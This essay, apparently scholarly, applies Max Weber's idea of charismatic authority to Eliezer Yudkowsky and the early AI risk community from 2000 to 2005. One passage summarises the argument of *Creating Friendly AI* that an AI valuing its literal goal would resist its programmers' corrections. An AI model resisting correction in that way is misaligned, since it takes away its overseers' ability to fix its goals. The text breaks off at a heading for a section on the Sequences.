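# Essays, fiction and authority in the early AI risk community, 2000 to 2014

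## Weber's charismatic authority, and how to tell it from intellectual influence

Between 2000 and 2014, a small community came to believe that people might one day build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines could end human history. Its members were at first scattered across mailing lists and blogs, and later concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area. They read one another's essays, argued in comment threads and gave money to a small research institute, and some changed careers. Many had studied mathematics, physics or computer science at university. Yet the community took most of its guidance from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who had no degree and held only posts he had helped to create.

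Educated people usually decide whom to trust on a technical question by looking at training, position and the opinion of other specialists. These criteria gave little help on superhuman AI in the early 2000s, because few academics had written about the danger. A reader could judge the arguments directly or rely on a person who seemed to have unusual insight. The two kinds of reader look much the same to an outsider, because they hold the same opinions, often in the same vocabulary, and both may donate money.

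The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) asked what makes people obey someone who has no office or tradition behind him, and he kept that question separate from whether the person deserves obedience. This makes his vocabulary more useful for understanding any particular reader than the hostile observers' charge that the community was a cult, or the sympathetic reply that a writer needs no diploma to make a sound argument.

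### People and venues

The history starts in the 1990s on the mailing list of the Extropians, futurists who discussed life extension, nanotechnology and artificial minds. Yudkowsky, born in 1979, joined as a teenager. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, and Nick Bostrom, later a philosopher at Oxford, also wrote there. Some members called themselves Singularitarians because they expected smarter-than-human intelligence to transform the world and wanted to help that change go well.

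In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, and around the same time he started a mailing list called SL4. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top level on his scale of how strange a future technology a person can contemplate calmly. Much of the discussion was about Friendly AI, his name for a superhuman AI designed to remain benevolent.

Blogs brought a larger audience. Hanson led Overcoming Bias, a blog on human error that opened in November 2006. Most of Yudkowsky's Sequences, several hundred linked essays on reasoning, science and AI, appeared there. In 2009 he helped to start LessWrong, a community blog where any member could post, comment and vote on each other's writing. His serial novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began publishing online in 2010, reached people who had never heard of either blog. The Singularity Institute renamed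 itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2014 Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* with Oxford University Press, and newcomers could then learn about the concern over AI from his book.

Yudkowsky's standing differed between venues. He was one of many contributors to the Extropian list, and he wrote alongside Hanson on Overcoming Bias. On SL4 and LessWrong he was a founder, with the practical powers that founders tend to keep over a forum.

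### Authority as obedience

*The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) defines authority as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which an authority is an expert. Weber's German word is *Herrschaft*, which the English translation also renders as "imperative control". He defines power separately, as the chance that someone can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever the reason. Authority requires some minimum of willingness among those who obey, but it doesn't require an organization, since the head of a household has it without any staff.

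Weber also uses "obedience" in a strict sense. A person obeys when he acts on a command because it is a command, whatever he thinks of its merits. Someone who donates to a charity because he has read an argument for doing so and found it sound has therefore not obeyed anyone.

Weber allowed that a person may obey out of submission or sympathetic agreement, and his classification did not depend on which. A follower's agreement with an order therefore does not rule out authority. The informative cases are those in which the follower's own judgment conflicted with the leader's instruction.

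Weber expressly excluded mere influence from his concept of authority. A bank with a monopoly can dictate terms to its customers, and people can sway others through erotic attraction or through skill in sport or discussion, but none of this counts as authority. The bank would have authority if it could give orders to other banks, claim their obedience whatever the orders contained, and probably get it. Weber added that the transitions are gradual. One of his examples was the salon, a regular gathering of guests around an admired host, which he thought could come very close to the borderline without crossing it. A blog with an admired founder and a few hundred regular commenters is a fair modern counterpart. The early AI risk community is hard to judge mostly because it was so close to this borderline.

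Weber then sorted authority by the reason people have for thinking it legitimate, and arrived at three types.

Legal authority rests on belief in enacted rules and in the right of those appointed under them to give orders. Tax inspectors and elected presidents both have this kind of authority. The chapter on it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* describes the person in charge as the holder of an office with a defined sphere of competence. People who obey him are obeying the law, and they owe him no obedience outside that sphere. His staff consists of officials who have shown adequate technical training.

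Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of custom. Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who edited the translation, explains in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that new legislation is impossible under traditional authority, so a ruler who innovates must pretend to revive an old rule that had fallen into disuse. Within the limits that custom sets, subjects owe loyalty to the ruler as a person, and he may act on whim.

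Charismatic authority rests on devotion to the exceptional sanctity, heroism or exemplary character of an individual, and to the order that he reveals.

If Yudkowsky had authority over his readers in Weber's sense, it was almost certainly charismatic. He was a self-taught writer on a subject with no history, so he could not draw on tradition, and his office in a tiny nonprofit gave him rights only over its employees. But he may equally have had no such authority, and been one of the people with great skill in discussion whom Weber mentions in passing.

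### How charismatic authority works

The word "charisma" means "gift of grace" and comes from early Christianity. Weber credited the church historian Rudolf Sohm with first clarifying the idea. Weber used the word for a quality that leads people to set an individual apart and treat him as having supernatural, superhuman or at least specifically exceptional powers. Ordinary people cannot acquire these powers, and followers treat the individual as a leader because of them.

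Weber's examples include shamans, berserkers, Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, and Kurt Eisner, the writer who led a revolution in Bavaria after the First World War. Weber cited Eisner as an intellectual carried away by his own success as a demagogue. He thought Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler but kept him on the list because, in his view, only how followers actually regard a leader matters to the sociologist. By the same test, whether Yudkowsky was brilliant or right about AI has no bearing on whether his authority was charismatic.

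According to Weber, charismatic authority exists only if followers freely recognize the leader's gift. He also holds that those called to the mission have a duty to recognize it and act accordingly, so the leader does not hold his position by consent, as an elected chairman does. Weber remarks that no prophet ever thought his quality depended on what the masses felt about him, and that military leaders of this type have always treated people who ignored them as delinquent in duty. Members of such a group see dissent as a moral failing, whereas members of a seminar see it as a mistake or a contribution.

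A charismatic leader must also prove his gift, originally by miracles, and must keep proving it. If he goes too long without success, and above all if his leadership does not benefit his followers, he is likely to lose his authority. One of Weber's examples is the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after droughts and floods as well as defeats, and who might have to abdicate, because misfortune showed that he was no true Son of Heaven. A writer who warns of a catastrophe decades away cannot offer it as proof in advance, and nobody would survive it to recognize his gift. He has to rely on other proof, such as smaller predictions, feats of reasoning, or perhaps the caliber of the people he convinces.

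The group around a charismatic leader has no officials, appointments, dismissals, careers or salaries. The leader calls helpers for qualities he sees in them, not for their technical training, and steps in when he finds one of them unequal to a task. The group also has no formal rules or precedents, and each case gets a new judgment. Weber quotes the Gospel formula "It is written . . . , but I say unto you" as the principle of every such leader. When two people's charismatic claims conflict, some kind of contest must settle the matter, because only one of them can be in the right.

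In a purely charismatic group, money arrives irregularly. Its members despise earning a steady income from regular work and live instead on booty or voluntary gifts, which are sometimes made on a grand scale and through foundations. Weber conceded that this often remains more an ideal than a fact. His example of an artistic discipleship, the circle of the German poet Stefan George, was meant to solve the problem of income by admitting only people with private means.

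Weber and Parsons both stress that charisma breaks with existing rules. Parsons writes in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that the charismatic leader always sets himself in conscious opposition to some established part of his society, and introduces a pattern of conduct that followers treat as a duty. But upheaval in a person's life can also come from reason, which Weber called an equally revolutionary force. In his account, reason either changes the circumstances in which people act, and so eventually their attitudes, or it "intellectualizes the individual". Charisma can reorient a person from within, as a result of suffering, conflict or enthusiasm. A physicist who leaves her field to work on AI risk may have been through either experience, and we can't tell which from her change of job alone.

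Finally, charisma raises the problem of succession. According to the entry *Routinization* in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, charisma belongs to a relationship between particular followers and a particular leader, so it cannot directly outlive him. For the group to last, personal charisma has to be turned into stable offices, rules or traditions, a process called routinization. The online textbook LibreTexts, in *Charismatic Authority*, lists six ways of finding the next leader: a search for a person with the right signs, a revelation, a choice by the old leader, a choice by his staff, inheritance by blood, and the transfer of charisma to an office, so that whoever holds the office has it. A group can begin routinization while its founder is alive and well, for instance by hiring a director and writing job descriptions.

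### Prophets, teachers and heads of schools

Weber's general account of charisma covers warlords and saviors as much as thinkers, but his treatment of the prophet bears more closely on a man who wrote essays. In *The Sociology of Religion*, Weber (1922) defines a prophet as a purely individual bearer of charisma who proclaims a religious doctrine or divine commandment by virtue of his mission. Unlike a priest, who dispenses salvation because he holds an office, a prophet has only a personal call, and almost no prophets came from the priestly class. He also spreads ideas for their own sake and charges no regular fee.

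Weber distinguished prophets from several kinds of teacher who resemble them. The Hindu guru has absolute power over his pupils, who must put obedience to him before loyalty to their families. Weber still counted him as a teacher, because he passes on knowledge he acquired from others and does so under a commission. A man can therefore receive great deference, and even obedience, without anyone attributing a revelation to him. The heads of schools of philosophy resemble prophets even less. Confucius had a temple in which the emperor made obeisance, but Weber classed him with Plato as an academic teaching philosopher.

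Weber distinguishes the prophet from the teacher by two features. One is emotional preaching, which he thought made the prophet more like a popular orator or political publicist than a teacher. The other, which he called decisive, is the proclamation of a truth of salvation through personal revelation. He therefore did not count Luther, Calvin or Wesley as prophets, because they claimed no new revelation, but he did count the founder of the Mormons, who claimed one. He also excluded Socrates, whose inner voice responded only to concrete situations, and only to warn or dissuade him.

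Under a strict reading of this rule, an atheist who offers arguments is not a prophet. That doesn't settle whether he has charismatic authority, because Weber applied charisma far outside religion. Weber also granted that the head of a philosophical school may resemble a prophet in some respects. Some Greek sages, including Pythagoras, were closer to prophets because they left a doctrine of how to live and made some claim to be saviors.

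Weber also distinguished two kinds of prophet. The ethical prophet, such as Zoroaster or Muhammad, is the instrument of a god and demands obedience as a duty. The exemplary prophet, such as the Buddha, shows the way to salvation through his own life. He appeals to the self-interest of people who crave salvation and recommends the path he took himself, without claiming a divine commission or imposing a duty to obey. Weber thought philosophy could also take this form when a school, such as the Cynics, lived as it taught.

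The exemplary type is the more plausible of the two for a writer who teaches people how to think, but it fits poorly with a definition of authority that depends on commands. A writer who says "this worked for me, try it" has not given a command, yet followers may imitate his habits, diction and choice of problems very closely.

### Where the charisma lies

Weber's wording leaves room for argument about whether charisma belongs to the leader or to his followers. He called it a quality of an individual personality, but a few lines later wrote that all that matters is how the followers regard the man. Most later writers adopted the first description, which is how "charismatic" came to mean magnetic or good on television.

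In *Charisma disenchanted*, the sociologist David Norman Smith (2013) argues from a close reading of Weber and his critics that charisma is a status followers confer by recognizing someone, rather than personal magnetism. In his view, the energy of the relationship comes from the followers, and leaders depend on a loyalty that is never assured. He thinks the error has political consequences, because people who see charisma as personal magnetism tend to regard charismatic rule as natural and full democracy as unlikely. In another article, *Faith, Reason, Charisma*, Smith traces part of the confusion to Sohm, the theologian from whom Weber took some of his vocabulary.

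The political scientist Mauro Barisione (2023), in *Reviving Metapersonal Charisma in Max Weber*, wants to move the concept further from the person. He grants that Weber spoke only of personal gifts in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, where he urged students to imagine something better than party bureaucrats. But he finds that in *Economy and Society* Weber also located charisma in offices, bloodlines, rituals of investiture and rhetoric. He also points to Weber's claim there that the charisma of the hero or magician awakens when something out of the ordinary happens, such as a drought, a great hunt or a military threat. Barisione infers that a charismatic leader is the person whose position and message best match what a frightened public already wants. He reports a related objection from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who held that the leader's mysterious gift is really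 the group's own belief, handed to a spokesman it was disposed to believe.

To show how his approach would work, Barisione uses the example of the Italian politician Matteo Salvini, whose personal qualities he considers ordinary. Salvini's party went from 4 percent of the vote in 2013 to 17 percent in 2018 and 34 percent in 2019, after an economic recession and during a dispute over migration. Barisione offers this as an illustration rather than an empirical case study. His caution is warranted, because a rising vote shows that a message appealed to voters, but they may simply have liked the policies. A growing readership is flawed evidence of charisma for the same reason.

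Smith's version is the most usable for anyone working from old posts and emails, because these show how readers treated a writer but not whether he had any special quality. But recognition alone doesn't explain why readers recognized some writers and not others, when dozens of clever people wrote about superhuman AI to the same readers on the same mailing lists. Barisione's point about the match between a message and an alarmed public helps explain why some message of this kind gained a following. It explains less well why so much of the attention went to one man, which seems hard to account for without considering something about him, or at least his prose.

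### Readers who never meet the writer

All but a few dozen of Yudkowsky's readers knew him only as text on a screen, but charisma in Weber's sense does not require physical presence. Weber wrote that the emotional preaching of the prophet remains what it is whether it spreads by the spoken word, by pamphlet or by any other kind of literary composition, and he gave the suras of Muhammad as an example. He also counted Napoleon, with his plebiscites, as a charismatic ruler, though few of the voters can have met him.

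Some of Weber's description nonetheless fits readers badly. He says the charismatic group rests on an emotional form of communal life, disciples often share their goods, and the leader calls his helpers one by one. None of this applies to someone reading a blog alone. Such a reader can also stop, reread a paragraph, look up the source and write a rebuttal, which a crowd in front of an orator cannot do. Text makes claims easier to check, though readers may not do so.

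Blogs and mailing lists fall somewhere between a pamphlet and a gathering. The writer answers comments, readers see who else approves, and the most enthusiastic may write to him, visit and end up working with him. Any charismatic ties would probably be strongest in that inner group and weaker among occasional readers.

### Seven tests

Six of the seven questions below come from Weber's account. The seventh comes from the ordinary meaning of intellectual influence, which is changing what people believe by giving them reasons they can check, without claiming a right to be obeyed.

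- GIFT: do readers credit the writer with powers that others cannot acquire? Praise for his intelligence is too little, since people praise many scholars. The sign to look for is a belief that no amount of study would enable someone else to do what he does.
- DUTY: do readers owe him agreement? The best evidence is the treatment of an informed person who disagrees, and whether the writer and his admirers regard that person as mistaken or as somehow at fault.
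- COMMAND: does he give orders, and do people obey them? Instructions from an employer to his staff belong to legal authority, and advice that readers weigh for themselves belongs to no kind of authority.
- PROOF: must he keep demonstrating the gift, and by what? Scholars also have to keep producing good work. When a scholar's result fails, however, he loses that result and some reputation, while a charismatic leader who fails for long enough loses his claim to be followed in anything.
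- CALLING: does he choose helpers for personal quality and devotion, with little regard to training?
- GIFTS OF MONEY: does he live on donations?
- SEPARABILITY: would the ideas persuade without his name? Here a yes points to intellectual influence. Evidence can come from people who met the argument secondhand, or who disliked the writer and accepted the argument anyway.

Some of these questions matter more than others. COMMAND is essential because Weber's definition of authority requires obedience. People may admire, imitate and show great deference to a person, but if nobody obeys, that person has no authority in Weber's sense. The answers to GIFT and DUTY determine whether such authority is charismatic. GIFTS OF MONEY is weak because nearly every charity and many university chairs depend on donations, so we would learn much only from a no. CALLING is not much stronger, since small start-ups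 also hire for zeal.

SEPARABILITY is an imperfect test, because an idea can spread without its author even when that author was charismatic. Weber thought that the followers of Jesus and Muhammad were drawn to the person, while those of the Buddha and the prophets of Israel were drawn more to the doctrine, but he called all of them prophets.

Deference means believing something because a trusted person believes it. Patients defer to doctors every day without thinking them superhuman. They trust a doctor because of licenses, medical schools and the opinion of other doctors, and they easily extend that trust to the next doctor on duty. A writer without credentials has no such backing. Readers may defer to him because they have checked some of his claims and found them sound, which is close to ordinary influence, or because they believe he has a gift.

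### Two clear cases

Joseph Smith, whom Weber considered a prophet in the full sense, was a farmer's son with little schooling. He said that an angel had led him to golden plates buried in upstate New York, and in 1830 he published the Book of Mormon as his translation of them. Eleven men signed statements that they had seen the plates. The answer to GIFT is yes, because his followers believed that he could translate and receive revelations by divine power. He spoke in the name of God, which made agreement a duty. The answer to COMMAND is also yes, because in 1831 his followers in New York left their farms and moved to Ohio after he announced a revelation telling them to go.

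Joseph Smith could also lose followers when proof of his gift seemed to fail. When the bank he had helped set up in Ohio collapsed in 1837, many members left the church, including some of its leaders, although the collapse had no logical bearing on whether he had seen an angel. The apostles chosen in 1835 included Brigham Young, a carpenter, and Heber Kimball, a potter. Members' offerings supported the work. After a mob killed Smith in 1844, several men claimed to succeed him, and the largest group followed Young. The answer on SEPARABILITY is no, since a reader who doubts the revelation has little other reason to accept the Book of Mormon as scripture.

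Paul Samuelson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the textbook *Economics* in 1948, and generations of students learned the subject from it. Many people thought him a genius, but the book was meant to teach ordinary students to do what he could do, whereas a charismatic leader's gift is one that others cannot acquire. Students had to give the expected answer in the examination, but that obligation was to the university, and they were free to disagree afterwards. The exercises were written as commands, but students did them because a lecturer had set them. Samuelson earned royalties from the book. William Nordhaus, who joined him as co-author in the 1980s, was a Yale professor with a doctorate in economics. Other textbooks explain supply and demand well without Samuelson's name on them.

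This second case also involves deference. A first-year student cannot check the unemployment statistics and takes them on trust. But the student trusts the profession that reviewed and adopted the book, and that trust carries over to whichever textbook the course uses next year.

Weber warned that his types hardly ever occur in pure form. In the same audience, one reader can test every step of an essay that another takes on faith. A single reader can also do both, checking the chapter on probability but deferring on the forecast about AI. Influence can turn into charisma over time. Someone who has checked twenty of a writer's arguments and found them good has a decent reason to trust the twenty-first, but a much worse reason to trust him on diet, romance or the foundations of physics. It is hard to say when trust in a good track record becomes belief in a special gift. The reverse can happen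 too, when a devoted admirer studies the subject for five years and starts to disagree. The answers to the seven questions therefore hold for particular people at a particular time. A donor who knew Yudkowsky in person in 2003 had very different dealings with him from a student who came across the novel in 2011.

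## A self-taught writer founds an institute, 2000 to 2005

Yudkowsky left school after the eighth grade and never attended high school or college. He learned mathematics, cognitive science and programming from books and from people he met online. He wrote about this on personal web pages in his late teens and around the age of twenty. There he described himself as a former child prodigy with an unusual kind of mind, strong in some respects and weak in others. He called people of this kind "Algernons", after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", and thought he was probably one of them.

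This was a claim to a gift in the sense of the GIFT test, since nobody can acquire an inborn difference in the brain through study. But a young man's opinion of his own mind doesn't establish anything until someone else shares it. The years from 2000 to 2005 are a good period for finding out who shared his, because much of the discussion took place on public mailing lists whose archives survive.

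### Essays that asked for an institution

In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new mailing list for Singularitarians. He described the Extropians, whose list he was leaving for this purpose, as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but reported a repeated complaint that they spent too little time on practical matters.

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that his own practical proposal, *The Plan to Singularity*, was open to the public. The very long web document gave a timeline, a strategy and a cost estimate for using open-source AI to start an AI industry, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon. One of its stated purposes was to propose an institution that would carry out the plan (Yudkowsky, 2000). In May he announced a technical companion, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, with the words "The theory of general intelligence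 has arrived." He asked readers to tell their friends and to have those friends tell theirs.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave the prospective supporters of such a plan a name and a kind of creed. Other people had used "Singularitarian" for someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity, a break in human history. Yudkowsky wanted the word to mean someone who works to bring that event about. He estimated roughly that a person who helps when a chance comes along fulfills 25 percent of the principle of activism, one who looks for chances fulfills 50 percent, and one who plans and creates them fulfills 80 percent. He published the text on the web without an editor or referee, gave it version numbers, and was still revising it in April 2001.

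At this stage he believed humanity's best chance lay in creating the Singularity "as fast as possible". He thought somebody would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that humanity could choose only which came first. He expected nanotechnology, the engineering of molecule-sized machines, to lead to a short war across the planet, whereas a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would condemn many living people to die of old age, and mentioned that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay that way.

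Yudkowsky also wrote that neither he, the novelist Vernor Vinge nor the Singularity Institute had any authority over other Singularitarians except what those Singularitarians voluntarily granted. He didn't want people to think in terms of leaders and followers. In his example, Alice has a million dollars, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill, so Alice funds Bob and Bob hires Carol. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to reach a goal all three already share.

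This disclaimer deserves some weight, since few prophets tell their readers that they can renounce most of the doctrine and keep their status. A charismatic leader's followers also recognize him freely, but the *Principles* never make recognizing Yudkowsky a duty. The duty he urged on readers was to the Singularity. He was strict mainly about keeping the Singularity separate from religion. He asked people with a mystical view of it to mention that view at most once, and he wanted everyone to regard those who confused technology with magic as posers.

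The tone of these pages, however, comes close to what Weber called emotional preaching. Yudkowsky listed child abuse, death, poverty and torture among the evils he could bear to think about because, he wrote, "I'm working to stop it. All of it. Permanently." He added that he felt none of the usual guilt about being comfortable in a suffering world, and that anyone could feel the same by trying to help save it.

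Yudkowsky could be relaxed about the text of his principles. In October 2000 Elaine Walker, a member of the Extropian list, praised an old version of the Extropians' principles as easy "to remember and to chant". Yudkowsky asked what she thought of his, looked through them again while writing the message, and said they needed revision.

### The institute and the office

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs who provided its initial funding. Its first purpose was to build the AI described in his essays. He soon added a note to the *Plan* saying that the institute's creation had made much of the document obsolete. He wrote that the institute might not need to start an industry and no longer planned to develop its AI by an open-source method.

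In May 2000 he signed his emails as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization whose associates were supporters rather than staff. By February 2002 he was signing them as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute.

On paper, the post of research fellow was an office in Weber's sense, because a nonprofit's board can dismiss a fellow and its money belongs to the corporation. Other posts followed. In 2004 the Singularity Institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, announced that Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, had become Advocacy Director, responsible for conferences, outreach and writing.

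But Yudkowsky was an unusual official. He had proposed the institute, helped to create it and then taken a job there. His main qualification for the job was that he had written the proposal. If he had resigned in 2001, a successor with a doctorate in computer science would have inherited his title and salary, but readers would probably have paid the successor less attention.

His position at the institute was real, but it explains very little of his influence. His standing came from the essays, and the institute gave him time to write more of them. Any influence he had over people who didn't work for him must have come from something other than his job. This isn't in itself evidence of charisma, because the founders of most small companies are in the same position.

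### Two texts on Friendly AI

On 15 June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky tried to work out how to design a mind that would stay benevolent while it rewrote itself. He argued that selfishness and the desire for power are products of human evolution, and that an AI would not acquire them just by becoming intelligent. He worried more about mistakes by the programmers.

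His remedy was to build an AI that treats its goals as an imperfect description of what its makers meant. Suppose a programmer types a goal incorrectly and then tries to correct it. An AI that values exactly what was typed has a reason to resist, because the change would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. If it instead treats the typed words as evidence of what the programmer meant, it has a reason to accept the correction.

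*Creating Friendly AI* runs to about 280 pages in the version MIRI later typeset, with a glossary of more than 40 pages and a reading list that includes fiction. No journal refereed it. The institute printed an endorsement by Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had led the AI company Webmind. Goertzel then did some of a referee's work publicly in a 2002 essay. He called the work a "fairly detailed theory" and proposed his own structure for an AI's values, which he thought more likely to survive repeated self-modification.

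In a chapter on policy, Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment, the proposal to give up a dangerous technology. He advised readers to practice selective support instead, which meant backing the projects that took Friendliness seriously. In 2001 hardly any such projects existed apart from the institute, so his advice was close to an appeal for donations.

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned from how an AI should hold its goals to what those goals should be. He asked readers to imagine a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond. Yudkowsky proposed that a superhuman AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree. He refused to list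 the values himself, partly because he did not want a few programmers to impose their morality on everyone else.

Unlike Weber's ethical prophet, Yudkowsky declined to announce a commandment. But the proposal still left the same few programmers to build the machine that would interpret everyone's wishes, which gave them a lot of responsibility even though they claimed no authority.

The institute also published this text itself, without a journal. Yudkowsky asked little of his readers except that they refrain from arguing about what a superintelligence should want, which he warned was enjoyable and drew effort away from the harder technical problem of giving it any stable goal. He opened by promising that the information would stay current "until late June, when I plan to have an unexpected insight". According to an added note, the insight took two days. Readers could hardly treat the text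 as revelation when its author expected to overturn it within weeks, although his joke also assumed that the next insight would be his.

### Disagreement on SL4

Readers could answer back on SL4. Outsiders could post there, including people who thought the institute was badly mistaken, but Yudkowsky ran the list and decided what belonged on it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics over "rehashing the basics". The associated chat room was looser. Its web page described it as "sometimes newbie-friendly. (Sometimes.)" and warned that a helpful stranger there might think "the Singularity is a kind of fish". The page gave times for Atlanta and called them Singularity Standard Time.

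Goertzel's messages illustrate how a well-qualified member dealt with the founder. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) wrote that Yudkowsky had asked him for something on the goal system of Novamente, the AI he was developing. He admitted that he still hadn't written it, because the subject was too hard to explain in isolation, and offered an unpolished section from a book draft instead. Two months later he said he would accept one use of "perceptual" in a Yudkowsky paper only if Yudkowsky explained what he meant by it, and Yudkowsky answered his comments in detail. In June they disagreed about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel thought Kurzweil was helping the public to understand the Singularity. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that Kurzweil had reacted to the idea of influencing the Singularity with "blank incomprehension".

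Goertzel eventually did part of what Yudkowsky had asked, when it suited him, and the two went on arguing, so he does not seem to have been simply obeying Yudkowsky.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was less friendly. In May 2003 he sent SL4 and another mailing list a numbered critique of the institute's work, which began by charging that it ignored the importance of politics in making AI safe. He objected in particular to Yudkowsky's low expectations of any regulations that Congress might adopt. Yudkowsky replied publicly to both lists on 10 May, and the argument split into many threads. On 26 May Hibbard (2003) pulled them together in one message, starting from Goertzel's suggestion that the quarrel came from different expectations about how AI would arrive. Some people expected a hard takeoff, in which a radical insight lets one system improve itself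 very fast, while others expected true AI to arrive gradually, and this affected how useful they thought legislation would be.

The institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. On a web page titled *SIAI critique*, where he collected the exchange, he still accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process" and said the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. Yet SL4's members had argued seriously with a hostile outsider for weeks, which many academic seminars would not have done.

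In August 2006 Richard Loosemore, a frequent critic, discussed a well-known experiment in which people judge it more probable that a woman named Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. Loosemore suggested that in ordinary conversation people take "bank teller" here to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so their answer may not be a mistake. Yudkowsky replied, "Old, old, old alternative hypothesis disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday." Psychologists had tested that reading in the early 1980s, but they kept arguing about how much of the effect it explains.

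Yudkowsky banned Loosemore from the list that month. Loosemore said he had been attacked repeatedly for questioning the institute's picture of AI, while defenders of the ban said his messages had been dishonest. Weber would have called the ban an exercise of power rather than authority, because anyone who controls a server can remove a member, whether or not the other members believe in his gift. In his 2009 essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had often been "the one running the server". He said that he usually supported moderators even when they were his opponents, and that a user who disliked the person in charge should leave, as he had once done.

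### The reversal

Between 2000 and about 2003 Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether a superintelligence would necessarily be ethical, the question that mattered most to his work. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, an intermediate stage, he recalled having been "sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical" and still rated this as probably true, but added that the invention of Friendly AI had complicated things. He also still thought that humanity might share a superintelligence's goal even if the superintelligence would exterminate everyone, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

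He described the reversal in a series of autobiographical essays on Overcoming Bias in 2008. As a teenager he had assumed that a more intelligent mind would be a more moral one. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he dismissed this as denial, since he had used his own intelligence to construct his code of ethics. Later, as a precaution, he began to ask what an AI should do if there turned out to be no objective morality for it to discover, but he did not give up the main plan.

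Work on the precaution gradually undermined the plan. An AI pursues the goals its design gives it, and greater intelligence makes it better at pursuing them without making it care about people. He eventually concluded that the AI he first wanted to build could have killed everyone. From then on he held that designers had to solve Friendliness before they built anything powerful, and he feared the careless haste he had recommended in 2000.

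The confession ought to have been awkward for anyone who had believed he had a special gift. He had been confidently wrong for years about the central question of his field, and an ordinary objection had identified the mistake at the start. If readers responded by checking his next confident claim more carefully, the confession weakened the case for his gift and served the same purpose as a correction in a scientific journal.

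Admitting his mistakes could also strengthen Yudkowsky's authority. The 2008 essays tell of a brilliant boy who goes astray and then finds his own way out. A critic raises the right objection early on, but the essays give most of the credit for the discovery to the older Yudkowsky. He referred to his past selves by name and year, as if they were other people, which made it easy to assign the errors to them and the wisdom to the narrator. The story also set him above researchers who still assumed that a superhuman AI would turn out well, since he could say that he had once made their mistake. Like the penance of Weber's Chinese emperor, a public confession can preserve a claim to lead. A path through error and recovery is also easier for readers to imitate than one that was correct from the beginning.

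Yudkowsky taught recovering from a mistake as a method. He later told an interviewer that a person who has made a mistake should "just say 'Oops'" and admit to having been "not even a little right". Anyone can apply that advice, including to his own claims. The confession probably strengthened his position with his regular readers, because they valued changing one's mind and had seen him do it on a very large question. Readers without that attachment would mostly have counted it against his forecasts. No one surveyed readers about this at the time, so this is an inference from how the essays present the episode.

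### Who saw a gift

Yudkowsky did not act as though he needed approval from senior people. In October 2000 Brian Atkins told the Extropians that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had attended Yudkowsky's talk on Friendly AI at a Foresight gathering. Atkins offered this as evidence that serious people were thinking about the subject. Yudkowsky, who was 21, replied that Minsky might be thinking about it, "but he hasn't gotten very far".

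The science writer John Horgan encountered the same manner in 2008, when he interviewed Yudkowsky on the video site Bloggingheads.tv. By Horgan's account, the interview went badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. He corrected this in a later article for *Scientific American*'s blog network, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he called Yudkowsky "no one's follower". He wrote that Yudkowsky's work gives off "the arrogance of the autodidact", with "edges undulled by formal education", and that this is part of his charm. Yudkowsky's essay on Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, had helped Horgan understand the theorem, or had given him "the illusion" of understanding it.

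Horgan liked Yudkowsky's manner but rejected his doctrine. Such charm gets a writer read and may bring him an interview without persuading the interviewer. In the same article, Horgan counted Yudkowsky among smart people who believe preposterous things and asked him why it was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalyzing people.

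Few of the people who argued with Yudkowsky in these archives credited him with powers that others could not acquire. Goertzel both praised and corrected him, and Hibbard thought him wrong and arrogant. The Atkinses backed him, but they may have done so because they believed he had a gift or simply as investors who had met a bright young man with a plan. The clearest exception involves some private role-play contests that he staged. He withheld the transcripts, but some readers took the results as a sign of unusual ability. On GIFT, the record for these years shows a large claim and only scattered recognition of it.

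He claimed less over time. By 2011 he described himself as a spoiled mathematics prodigy who had never done the training and knew almost no advanced mathematics by a mathematician's standards. He had watched a younger colleague prove in 30 seconds a result that he had spent an hour failing to prove. He consoled himself that when he looked at that colleague's conclusions and said they were wrong, he was right perhaps half the time. He still found this talent mysterious, but the colleague could check whether he was right.

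## The Sequences, 2006 to 2009

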